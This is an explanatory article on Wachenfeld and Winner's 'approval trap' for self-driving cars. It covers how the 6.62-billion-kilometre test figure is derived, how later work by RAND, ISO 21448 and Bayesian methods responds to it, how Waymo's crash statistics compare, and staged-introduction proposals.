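# "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles" by Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner: The Problem of Proving Self-Driving Cars Safe Before Approval

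## The chapter and why existing car tests need a driver

Carmakers test a new model for years before they sell it, and these tests have always included a human driver. In *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, Wachenfeld and Winner (2015) examined how removing the driver affects the tests. They concluded that the established methods no longer work, and that using them anyway would take 6.62 billion test kilometres for a car that drives itself on motorways. A manufacturer could therefore have a technically finished car but no affordable way to prove it safe. They call this the approval trap (*Freigabefalle*) and see three ways out: introducing automation in steps, reducing the number of test situations, and using other test tools alongside road driving.

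Wachenfeld and Winner both worked at FZD, the Institute of Automotive Engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Winner led the institute for 20 years until he retired in September 2021. Before that, he was responsible for driver assistance systems at the supplier Bosch. Their chapter is part of *Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2015), a collection on the technical, legal and social sides of self-driving cars. The Daimler and Benz Foundation funded the collection. The English edition, *Autonomous Driving* (2016), edited by Markus Maurer, J. Christian Gerdes, Barbara Lenz and Winner, has 32 chapters and is free to read.

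Release is the decision that a finished vehicle may go from development into series production and use. It depends on requirements from customers, standards and the law. Type approval is an authority's certificate that a type of vehicle meets the legal requirements. A manufacturer needs evidence of safety for both. It also needs this evidence because product liability law makes it pay for harm that a defective car causes.

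### A strict rule, then an open ratio

The word *Freigabefalle* is four years older than the chapter. Winner and his Darmstadt colleague Alexander Weitzel used it in the title of a paper for a colloquium in April 2011, whose proceedings are Bruder and Winner (2011), *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung*. According to a footnote, the paper builds on the 2009 handbook chapter "Quo Vadis, FAS?" by Winner and Wolf (FAS is the German abbreviation for driver assistance systems). In 2011, Google's self-driving project had just become public, and some manufacturers were announcing production-ready autonomous cars by 2020. Winner and Weitzel found that date technically plausible, but they thought everyone had overlooked admission to the road, which they called a possible "showstopper".

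As Wachenfeld and Winner read the legal principles of Western countries, a self-driving car may not raise the risk for any group of people it carries or meets. These groups include its own passengers, people in the cars ahead, behind and oncoming, cyclists, moped riders, pedestrians, and farmers driving cows or sheep along a country road. Before the car goes on the road, somebody has to show with recognised methods that it will not put any of these groups at greater risk than they face today.

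The chapter of 2015 no longer insists on this. Wachenfeld and Winner start from the fact that automation prevents some accidents and causes others, because no human is there to step in when the machine fails. Risk, for them, is the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. They then divide the risk that automation adds by the risk that it avoids:

V_acc = R_add / R_avo

V_acc is the highest value of this ratio that a society accepts. If automation prevented 100 accidents a year and caused 20 new ones of the same severity, the ratio would be 0.2 and traffic would be safer. A ratio above 1 would mean more dangerous traffic.

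Wachenfeld and Winner decline to name an acceptable value for the ratio. They say nobody has yet shown that it must be below 1 for release, though most people would assume so. They point to motorcyclists, who accept considerable extra risk in return for freedom and pleasure, and whom society allows to do so. They also point to nuclear power, where Germany, the United States and Japan have accepted quite different levels of risk, and which Germany later decided to phase out. In their view, the acceptable ratio comes out of a public argument among the people the technology affects, and an engineer cannot calculate it.

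The motorcycle is weaker evidence than it seems. Motorcyclists mainly endanger themselves, according to the chapter, and the danger they pose to others lies somewhere between that of a bicycle and that of a car. A self-driving car with a ratio above 1 would put its extra risk on pedestrians and other drivers who may get nothing in return. A single ratio does not cover this case, which the 2011 rule did. A car that saved many of its own passengers but made crossing the street somewhat more dangerous could score well below 1, even though it would have failed the 2011 rule.

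Severity is also a difficulty, because adding up risks requires a common scale for deaths, injuries and vehicle damage. Everyone agrees on the order of severity, but researchers dispute how many serious injuries equal one death. The weighting matters because automation might well reduce severe crashes while adding light ones. Wachenfeld and Winner leave the weighting open. In their later calculation, they count only fatal accidents and require a ratio below 1, which they label a worst case and an assumption.

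A report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute may explain why Winner became more cautious. In *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014) still demand that any extra risk stay within what society accepts. But they add that this limit may have no explicit definition and may just follow from the safety technology of the day and what drivers are able to do. If so, manufacturers can't look up how much extra risk is acceptable.

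### Four kinds of system and one fallback

Today's tests include driver ability as controllability, which is a human driver's ability to correct or override what the vehicle does. Wachenfeld and Winner examine the four kinds of system that manufacturers had released by 2015 and find controllability in all four.

For a car without automation, the manufacturer shows that components stay below a maximum failure rate and that test drivers can handle the vehicle. It then assumes that customers can handle it too. The record supports this assumption, since people drive more kilometres than they used to, yet the number of accidents has stayed constant and deaths have fallen.

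Assisting systems take over part of the driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead, and a lane keeping assistant helps with steering. Engineers must also test the new function, but the industry's code of practice leaves responsibility for the car's behaviour with the driver, who must be able to take over. The same holds for partly automated cars, which combine the two functions to steer and brake by themselves while the driver supervises. This arrangement becomes harder to rely on, since the system is meant to relieve drivers of work but still requires them to stay alert.

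Emergency systems still leave the driver some control, even though they act when nobody can expect the driver to supervise them. Electronic stability control brakes single wheels when the driver has plainly lost control of the car, and an emergency brake assistant acts when a human could no longer react in time to prevent a rear-end collision. In 2011, Winner and Weitzel called collision mitigation the one case where the driver no longer serves as a safety net. They considered it tolerable because the task is so narrow. The system has to judge about one second before an impact, in a situation that occurs roughly once in a million kilometres. "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles" adds that drivers can override emergency systems by steering or accelerating, and that engineers can set the systems to act rarely, which avoids false alarms, because no manufacturer promises that they will act every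 time. Engineers cannot do the same with an autonomous car, because it cannot decline to drive when it is unsure of the situation and count on a human to carry on.

Safety ratings for car electronics also take the driver into account. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades a possible fault by the harm it could do, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well people can control the fault. A table by Fach and colleagues in the 2011 proceedings divides controllability into three classes, weighted 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A life-threatening fault in an everyday situation is rated safety level B if drivers can control it easily, and D, the strictest level, if they mostly cannot. Without a driver, the fault that was rated B moves up to D, unless other road users can still cope with it.

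Fach and colleagues also describe how Mercedes-Benz finds the right class. To test an automatic brake, engineers had ordinary people follow another car in a driving simulator. The car ahead braked fully for no reason, and the engineers counted how many people ran into it. Proving the easiest class this way would take so many participants that it remains theoretical, so experts judge those cases and try to put themselves in the place of an average driver. Part of the evidence for today's cars is therefore expert opinion about what people can manage.

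### What today's tests involve

Before Mercedes-Benz released the 2009 E-Class, its test cars covered 36 million kilometres. Wachenfeld and Winner, citing Fach's group, add that a single assistance system can require up to 2 million kilometres of test driving.

In the 2011 table of Fach and colleagues, some 2 million kilometres with more than 1,000 drivers served to test a whole set of systems at once, including lane keeping, blind-spot assistance and automatic braking. The testing effort per system was therefore lower than the chapter suggests. Even so, this distance produced few activations of the automatic brake. The first stage acted once in 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres, or 20 to 40 times in the entire trial, and the second, more critical stage never acted. Fatal accidents are far rarer than first-stage activations, so engineers would have to drive much farther on public roads to observe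 them.

Such driving is one part of a test concept, in which engineers analyse the object under test, decide which situations to test it in (test case generation), run the tests (test execution) and evaluate the results. Execution usually begins in pure simulation. Engineers then add real parts as they become available, using test benches, driving simulators and test grounds, and finish on public roads. Because every simulation simplifies the world, every safety-relevant function in a production car that Wachenfeld and Winner know of has also been tested in a real vehicle.

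Wachenfeld and Winner judge a test concept by seven criteria. The test should be representative and valid, so its cases should cover the conditions the car will meet, including snow and frost as well as mild sunny days, and its results should hold for real traffic. Engineers must be able to vary the test enough to run every planned case, and to observe enough of it to tell whether the car passed. The test should also be cheap and quick, repeatable after a fault has been fixed, available early in development, and safe for everybody involved, including road users who do not know that they are taking part. Wachenfeld and Winner consider current tests adequate for the four kinds of system above, although recalls of millions of vehicles show that these tests miss some faults.

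### The driving licence as a hidden part of the test

Even 36 million kilometres are only a sample of what customers will encounter. Engineers choose test cases from the specification, from an analysis of risks, or from the range of values that can occur at the system's interfaces, and whichever method they use, they treat driver and car as one system. What allows them to stop after a limited number of cases is an inference that normally goes unspoken:

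1. A test driver copes with this car in the situations tested.
2. Every customer who drives the car will have a driving licence, and so a general ability to drive.
3. Customers will therefore also cope with the relevant situations that nobody tested.

Wachenfeld and Winner's argument depends on the role of the licensed driver in existing approval. When a manufacturer releases a car, nobody examines the customer's driving, because the law already covers that through licensing. The test cases and the driver's licence together make up the accepted measure of safety. Once the machine drives, there is no licensed driver to rely on. Success in a thousand test situations is then evidence only about those situations, and extending the result to all others needs a new justification.

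It might seem enough to put the machine through a driving test. German law grants a licence to applicants who have reached a minimum age, are suited to driving, have had training, and have passed a theoretical and a practical examination. The examinations are not the obstacle, the two engineers say. The difficulty lies in the plain-looking provisions on age, suitability and eyesight, because these quietly presuppose a human life. A person who meets them has:

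- experienced hundreds of thousands of kilometres as a road user (the chapter gives no source for this figure);
- learned how people behave towards one another by growing up among them;
- acquired general cognitive abilities;
- trained the coordination of senses and movement.

The chapter's argument is supported by how short driver training is. German learners need little more than 21 hours of theory and 9 of practice, according to the chapter's comparison of transport systems. Thirty hours can be enough only because learners already have nearly everything else that driving requires.

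The inference requires only that licensed people have, on the whole, managed with newly released cars, and decades of accident figures show that they have. It can hold even if the licence itself guarantees very little. Winner and Weitzel themselves remarked that people keep learning after the driving test, and that the roads would be more dangerous if they did not. A new driving computer has no such record, and one computer's record may not apply to the next, because computers need not resemble each other in ability as healthy adults do.

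In 2011 Winner and Weitzel called for a substitute for the driving licence, a measure of driving skill that would rate humans and machines on the same scale, much as the Elo rating does for chess players. It would have to cover perception, cognition and action, be valid for the area of use, yield clear grades and be affordable to apply. Developers must not be able to train their machine for the test, because it is meant to show how the machine behaves in situations it does not know. Winner and Weitzel compared the effort to the genome project and predicted that without a generally accepted measure no autonomous vehicle would be admitted to public roads. Four years later Wachenfeld and Winner still knew of no valid method for testing these abilities in a technical system.

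Test execution is also a problem. On today's test drives, a professional sits at the wheel and drives or supervises as the customer later will. No customer supervises an autonomous car, so a test driver who watches the road and intervenes adds a safeguard that the finished product will lack. Some autonomous cars may also travel empty, and other road users could behave differently towards them than towards a test car with someone in the driver's seat. This second concern seems weaker for a car that only takes over on motorways, where somebody will usually be sitting behind the wheel anyway, and the chapter gives no measurement of the effect's size.

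### Why aviation and rail offer little help

Aircraft have flown on autopilot for decades and some trains run without drivers, so their approval methods look like an obvious model. Wachenfeld and Winner compare the three systems in a table that they take largely from the work of Weitzel and colleagues. These are some of its entries:

| | Air | Road | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic space closed by law | Yes | Only in special cases | Yes |
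| Operator relies on sight | Only in special cases | Yes | Only in special cases |
| External monitoring | Air traffic control | None | Control centre |
| Training, theory and practice | Over 750 and over 1,500 hours | Over 21 and over 9 hours | About 800 and about 400 hours |
| Accident investigation | Every accident, by an independent state body | Individual cases, by certified experts | Every accident, by an independent state body |
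| New model | About every 20 years | Every 5 to 7 years | About every 20 years |

Civil aviation is not fully automated, because pilots stay on board to operate and supervise the aircraft even though they seldom fly by hand. An autonomous car has no such supervisor. Some trains are fully automated, such as those on an underground line in Nuremberg, but the law bars everyone else from the track, and interlocking logic and a control centre prevent collisions between trains. Much of the trains' safety therefore comes from their surroundings, which whoever approves them can rely on.

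A car on a public road shares it with anyone else who uses it, and no outside controller monitors the traffic as a whole. Motorways are more like railways because pedestrians and cyclists may not use them, but human drivers still share the lanes. Some knowledge from rail and aviation applies to cars, for instance on the reliability of safety-relevant components. Car models also change faster than aircraft models, so a carmaker has to produce new evidence of safety every few years, while an airliner's evidence can serve for about two decades.

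## How the calculation reaches 6.62 billion test kilometres

Wachenfeld and Winner cannot rely on a licensed driver when assessing a self-driving car, and the only other basis they know of for comparing it with today's traffic is accident statistics. They therefore calculate how far the car would have to drive before its accident record could show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. They describe the calculation as theoretical and its assumptions as freely chosen.

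### From accident statistics to a test distance

In 2012 the German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents, and vehicles in Germany covered 709 billion kilometres. That makes one fatal accident per 210 million kilometres, the reference distance for all German roads. For the Autobahn alone, it is 662 million kilometres.

These are averages, and the actual gaps between accidents vary by chance. Wachenfeld and Winner describe the variation with the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events that happen independently of one another:

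P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!, where λ = s_test / s_perf

P(k) is the probability of exactly k accidents during the test, and λ is the expected number of accidents. λ equals the test distance, s_test, divided by s_perf, the average distance the vehicle drives between accidents. Both distances are easier to handle as multiples of the reference distance. The multiple for s_test is the distance factor and the multiple for s_perf is the performance factor, so λ also equals the distance factor divided by the performance factor.

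If an autonomous car is twice as good as human-driven traffic and both cover two reference distances, the expected number of fatal accidents is one for the autonomous car and two for the human drivers. But the autonomous car has a 37% chance of exactly one fatal accident, and the human drivers have a 14% chance of none. If both happen, the better car looks worse. All the combinations in which the better car has more fatal accidents add up to a probability of about 18%, so two reference distances are too few.

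Wachenfeld and Winner set two conditions for a usable test. A vehicle worse than human traffic may pass by luck with a probability of at most 5%, the usual significance level in science. If the test allows no accidents at all, this means e^(−a) = 0.05 for a distance factor a, which gives a = 3.0. But a vehicle exactly as good as human traffic also passes this test only 5% of the time. The second condition is therefore a probability of success of 50%, and to reach it the vehicle has to be better than the traffic it is compared with. Solving the formula for both conditions gives these values:

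| Fatal accidents allowed | Distance factor | Performance factor for a 50% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |

Wachenfeld and Winner round the values in the last row to a car twice as good and ten reference distances, which gives 2.1 billion kilometres for German roads in general and 6.62 billion for the Autobahn. Without rounding, the Autobahn figure would be 6.96 billion. The rounding makes the test slightly lenient, since the error probability with exactly ten reference distances and five accidents is 6.7%. A strict tester could allow only four accidents, but a car twice as good would then pass 44% of the time.

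The required distance therefore depends on how much better the car is than human traffic. A car 4.3 times as good could need only about 2 billion Autobahn kilometres, provided it had no fatal accident in that distance. A car only 1.2 times as good would need roughly 90 reference distances, or some 60 billion kilometres. The 6.62 billion kilometres is about 184 times what Mercedes-Benz drove for the E-Class, and 100 cars travelling day and night at 100 km/h would need 75 years to cover it.

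Wachenfeld and Winner point out the irony that the Autobahn is easier to drive on but requires a longer test. Fatal accidents are so rare there that the reference distance is more than three times as long. Engineers may also have to drive the whole test distance again if they change the system, and testing both with and without passengers could double it.

### When the count starts again

The same test has since entered ISO 21448, the industry standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) trace this in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review from the Darmstadt institute where Winner and Wachenfeld worked. An example in the standard's annex uses the same formula and zero-accident condition to derive the test distance for an automatic emergency brake.

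According to Betschinske and colleagues, a car fails if the dangerous event occurs before the end of the test. Depending on how severe the event could be, engineers must then modify the system and start a new test. They may not extend the test instead, because every extension gives a bad car another chance to pass by luck. A manufacturer that began in the top row of the table and moved down a row after each accident would pass a car no better than human traffic about 13% of the time, instead of 5%. Sequential tests, which statisticians design for continuous evaluation, allow testers to continue after an accident, but they do not make the shortest possible test much shorter unless the tester accepts that most good cars will fail.

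The required confidence level is also a choice. ISO 21448 does not set one, and its example uses 67%, which requires a test distance of only 1.1 times the reference distance. Betschinske and colleagues consider lowering the level without good justification a serious threat to the validity of the result. They also quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive without constant supervision as for today's supervised systems. That amount of testing is feasible, but it does not provide the statistical proof that Wachenfeld and Winner were asking for.

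### The American version

Kalra and Paddock asked the same question about the United States in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation published a year after the German chapter. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They counted people killed, whereas Wachenfeld and Winner counted fatal accidents. They also included all traffic, even motorcycles, because they had in mind a car that can drive anywhere. To estimate how long the testing would take, they assumed 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

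| What the test should show, for deaths | Miles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no deaths during the test (95% confidence) | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Rate estimated to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (95% confidence, 50% chance of success) | 5 billion | 225 |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 518 |

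The two calculations agree, since 275 million miles is three American reference distances, the same multiple as in the first row of the German table. For the car with 20% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock replaced the Poisson distribution with a normal one and got 54 reference distances, while the exact formula gives about 63. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", and that some uncertainty will remain even with other methods.

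### Do the assumptions hold?

In a Poisson process, accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. Human drivers fit this fairly well, since one person's mistake on the A5 has little to do with another's on the A9. But cars running identical software share the same faults. If a certain kind of low sun blinds one of them, it may blind the whole fleet on the same evening and cause a cluster of accidents. An accident-free test is then weaker evidence of safety, because the fleet may just not have encountered such conditions yet. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require test routes to cover the relevant situations, both known and unknown. Engineers could satisfy the formula by driving only in fine weather on one stretch of motorway, but they would learn little about how the cars handle other situations.

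The reference distance also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test lasting decades would compare autonomous vehicles with drivers and cars of the past.

Another problem is that Wachenfeld and Winner divide all kilometres by the number of accidents, although an accident often involves several vehicles. Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, warns about this mismatch in its safety statistics. In American police data a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so the rate at which vehicles are involved in crashes is 1.8 times the rate of crashes. A test fleet that counts every accident involving one of its cars should be compared with this higher rate. If 1.8 also held for fatal accidents on the Autobahn, which is uncertain, the reference distance would shrink to 368 million kilometres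 and the test from 6.62 billion to about 3.7 billion. A test of that length would still be impractical before approval.

### Counting milder accidents

Fatal accidents make the test long because they are so rare, and the obvious reply is to count something more common. Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld (2015), in *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles*, slides for a seminar in November of that year, list Autobahn reference distances for 2013 by severity. Multiplied by ten, they give the following test distances:

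| Accidents counted | Reference distance, million km | Ten reference distances, million km |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.67 | 17 |
| With injuries | 12 | 120 |
| With serious injuries | over 40 | over 400 |
| Fatal | 660 | 6,600 |

The first row seems to leave out accidents with injuries, since the slides' totals give 1.5 million kilometres for all accidents. With either figure, the test would be shorter than the E-Class's 36 million kilometres.

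Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued against the RAND figures on the grounds that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal and will still be there in driverless cars. Counting crashes, he read from the RAND graph that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year. That figure is for the shortest version of the test, in which the fleet must have no crashes. To show with 80% probability of success that a car has 20% fewer reported crashes than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 65 million miles would be needed, or 161 million for reported injuries.

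Whether mild accidents can stand in for deaths depends on how mild and severe accidents are related. Seat belts protect people equally well in automated and human-driven cars only if the crashes are alike. If automation prevents severe accidents but adds mild ones, a count of all accidents would make a good car look bad. A more worrying case is a car that never scrapes a bumper but fails to recognise a stationary lorry once in 100 million kilometres. It would pass a test based on mild accidents and be several times deadlier than human drivers on the Autobahn. Mild accidents can therefore show quickly that a car is bad, or that it is good at avoiding mild accidents. A claim about deaths needs an additional argument that severe accidents follow the same pattern as mild ones.

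### Crediting what engineers knew beforehand

The Poisson test assumes that nothing is known about the car before the test begins. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that no company would put a car on the road knowing nothing about it. The company will already have verified parts of the design, run simulations and built in simple safety systems that can stop the car. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a probability set before the test, which the test data then raise or lower.

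A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible accident rate, which nobody has. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs only the assessor's confidence that the car has reached its engineering goal and a lower limit on the plausible accident rate. It then uses the probability distribution that fits these two inputs and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than American drivers, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets it. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than human drivers. The odds that it is worse start at 1 to 9 and have to fall to 1 to 19 for 95% confidence. Each accident-free mile lowers them a little, and they reach 1 to 19 after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts with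 only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

On the Autobahn, the optimistic version would still take about 500 million kilometres, some 14 times the E-Class programme. The distance it requires also rises sharply if people die during testing. For a claim that takes about 5 billion miles in the RAND calculation, Zhao and colleagues need 79 billion if there are 43 deaths.

They also quantify the restart problem. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and then receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. At 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million accident-free miles rather than the full 69 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the original test.

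The result depends on where the 90% comes from. Betschinske and colleagues find that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify fewer kilometres. No standard method exists for turning expert knowledge or experience with earlier models into a starting probability, and small changes to software can greatly alter its behaviour. Until such a method exists, they recommend starting without a preference, which for the accident-free test again gives three reference distances. A member of Zhao's team wrote in December 2025, in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how confident one is beforehand.

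Incomplete failure records can also mislead an assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. When the records show only that it failed, and not in which way, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

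Treating the vehicle as a black box is too pessimistic, as the Bayesian reply argues. But high confidence before the road test would require a valid test of a machine's driving ability, which Wachenfeld and Winner could not find. Zhao's team calculates how many test kilometres such evidence would replace, but does not provide the evidence.

### Waymo's driverless kilometres

The calculation was hypothetical in 2015, because nobody had driven even a hundredth of the distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver. That is 2.1 times the German reference distance for fatal accidents, or 0.66 times the reference distance for the Autobahn.

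The company takes its crashes from the reports that American law requires of it, whoever was at fault. For comparison it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of them, but makes no such correction for the other categories. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, had used this method at 56.7 million miles. These are the results through June 2026, with the crash numbers worked out from the published differences:

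| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Fatal only | not published separately | not published separately | too few miles for a significant result |

The first three differences are statistically significant. Under the Poisson table, three serious crashes are acceptable after 7.8 reference distances, and Waymo has driven about 58, so it passes easily. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but this 100% reduction means little because human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance. An accident-free test must be long enough for human drivers to have 3.0.

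*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general picture. The institute, which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Its researchers picked out the crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

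This is strong evidence that a driverless car can be much safer than the human drivers around it, but it does not answer Wachenfeld and Winner's question of how to prove this before release. Waymo drove these miles as an operating service with paying passengers, and it describes the figures as validation after deployment. It relies on an internal safety case when deciding whether to deploy. The figures also combine several generations of software and hardware, because dividing them would leave too few miles for each. Under a strict reading of the Poisson test, the count would have restarted with every version.

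The roads differ as well. Waymo has driven only limited distances on freeways and therefore publishes no comparison for them. In August 2026 it was only about to begin driverless tests on the freeways of Dallas. Some of its largest reductions were in injury crashes at intersections (96%) and those involving pedestrians (93%), settings that a motorway does not have. Injury crashes fell by 48% in rear-end collisions, which are also typical of motorways. Applying the overall 82% reduction to an Autobahn pilot would probably overestimate its benefit.

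The price of a kilometre has changed since 2015, because a taxi company earns money on its journeys, whereas a carmaker pays for every test kilometre. But the company can earn that money only once somebody has let the cars onto the road. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its taxi fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March. The fleet added around 50 million miles in three months. At that pace it would reach 2.1 billion kilometres in about five years and 6.62 billion in about 19.

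### Why supervised kilometres do not count

Tesla's customers drive long distances while supervising software that steers, brakes and accelerates. These kilometres don't count towards the 6.62 billion because they reflect the safety of the software and an attentive human together, and existing car tests already cover that combination.

Testing with a supervising driver can make the software look much safer than it is. Suppose the software alone would cause 50 times as many fatal accidents as a human driver, and the supervising driver prevents 99 out of 100. Together they would have half as many fatal accidents as ordinary traffic. Supervision can also make the software look less safe, because it creates dangers that a driverless car does not have. As IIHS explains, watching a machine is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much. Of the 89 Waymo crashes in its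 study that people would have reported to the police, 25 happened under human supervision, and the researchers excluded them from the driverless crash rate.

Companies could instead count how often the human has to take over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these interventions useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety decisions. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, usually in a simulation, and then show that the simulation is accurate.

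## The first way out: introducing automation in steps

The 6.62 billion test kilometres apply to a car that can drive itself anywhere on the Autobahn from its first day on sale. Wachenfeld and Winner's first way out is to increase speed, area of use and degree of automation in small steps, so that manufacturers have less to prove at a time. If a manufacturer has already obtained the release of a function and customers keep using it in the same way, the release can carry over to a new system. If the function grows, only the added part needs new evidence, and a smaller addition needs less.

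Wachenfeld and Winner do not settle where to begin. Developers would choose a motorway traffic jam, because the cars move slowly and pedestrians and cyclists have no access. For proving safety statistically, it is better to start where human drivers have accidents most often, because this shortens the reference distance. A traffic jam is a poor choice by that standard, since deaths are rare at walking pace. Wachenfeld and Winner do say that an autonomous vehicle without any intermediate steps "seems unlikely".

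The argument works better for speed and area than for the degree of automation. If a car that drives itself at 60 km/h is later allowed to drive at 80, much of the evidence about how it recognises lanes and vehicles still applies. But once the driver of a supervised system is allowed to look away, customers use the system differently, and the old release no longer applies. Evidence about brakes and sensors remains useful, but the manufacturer still has to take one large step, even after many small ones.

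### When neither safety nor danger can be proved

Wachenfeld submitted his dissertation, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), in Darmstadt in October 2016. In it he accepts that nobody can afford to prove safety statistically before introduction, and asks whether anybody could prove the opposite. He uses figures for 2013, when the Autobahn's reference distance for fatal accidents was 592 million kilometres.

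Suppose an automated car drives about as safely as an inexperienced young driver. Based on a British study of accident risk, Wachenfeld takes this to mean that it is a fifth as safe as average traffic, with one fatal accident every 118 million kilometres. It would take four fatal accidents to show, with an error probability of 1%, that the car is worse than human traffic, and on average the fourth would come after about 470 million kilometres. That is 13 times the distance of the E-Class programme, so proving before introduction that this car is dangerous is as hard as proving that a good car is safe.

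Because nobody has proved the car either safe or dangerous, people who bear the risk can object to it and people who would benefit can defend it. Wachenfeld responds by replacing the single safety requirement with two.

Users choose to take the risk, so they should receive an honest estimate of how unsafe the car might be at worst. Even 100 million test kilometres without a fatal accident would show, with 99% confidence, only that the car is at most 27 times as dangerous as average Autobahn traffic. For comparison, Wachenfeld notes that motorcycling in Germany causes about 15 times as many deaths per kilometre as driving a car.

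Other road users can hardly avoid automated cars, so society should set a maximum number of accidents per year. As an example, Wachenfeld fits a trend line to the yearly number of fatal accidents on the Autobahn from 1992 to 2014. The yearly figures scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 39. Up to 39 additional fatal accidents per year would be within the usual fluctuation, so he proposes 39 as the limit.

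The 39 accidents are too few to show up in national statistics, but they are still harmful, and they equal about a tenth of the 379 fatal accidents on the Autobahn in 2013. Wachenfeld presents the limit as a proposal for debate and leaves open how much harm people should accept from a machine.

### Testing, introduction and supervision

In the testing phase, test drivers prevent accidents while engineers accumulate test kilometres under conditions that match later use. The phase ends with a release for use instead of a release for production, because manufacturers can now activate software in cars they have already sold.

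One of Wachenfeld's simulated cases starts with 29.6 million test kilometres, about 5% of the reference distance. He chooses this distance so that a single fatal accident soon afterwards, which could happen to a safe car by chance, would not count as proof that the car is worse than human drivers. Completing the distance shows little about how safe the car is. At his assumed €2.65 per kilometre, it would cost about €78 million, compared with €17.5 billion for the 6.62 billion kilometres.

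In the introduction phase, customers use the cars without supervision, but the whole fleet may drive only a limited distance. With Wachenfeld's formulas, the first limit follows in three steps:

1. The cars had no fatal accident in 29.6 million kilometres. With 95% confidence, they therefore drive at least 9.9 million kilometres on average between fatal accidents.
2. Society tolerates 39 fatal accidents a year. To keep the probability of exceeding this number at 5%, the expected number may be no higher than about 30.
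3. The fleet may therefore drive about 30 times 9.9 million kilometres, or roughly 300 million kilometres a year. That is 0.13% of all Autobahn traffic.

Every kilometre without a fatal accident improves the worst-case estimate and raises the limit, and every fatal accident lowers it. If the fleet uses its full allowance and nobody dies, the limit doubles about every 25 days. The phase ends when the record proves the cars either safer or less safe than human traffic, this time with an error probability of 1%. Wachenfeld simulated four cars of different quality:

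| Safety compared with human traffic | Average distance between fatal accidents | Result | Time after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 59 million km | Proved less safe | 0.29 years |
| One fifth | 118 million km | Proved less safe | 0.46 years |
| 1.34 times | 793 million km | Proved safer | 3.35 years |
| 10 times | 5.9 billion km | Proved safer | 0.62 years |

The length of the test before introduction hardly matters for the car that is 1.34 times as safe. Wachenfeld also tried 2.67 million and 100 million test kilometres, and the proof that the car is safer came in the fourth year each time, because customers drive nearly all of the distance it requires. The number of accidents that society tolerates matters far more, because a society that tolerates almost none would never find out whether automation is safer. With a limit of three fatal accidents a year instead of 39, the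 proof does not arrive within the 30 simulated years. With a limit of zero, fewer than 2,000 cars would be in use after 30 years.

These times are optimistic because the simulation uses average accident numbers and leaves out chance. It also assumes that neither the cars nor the traffic around them change, whereas manufacturers update their software many times in three years. Shared faults could also cause clusters of accidents, which could push the fleet over the limit more easily than the formula predicts.

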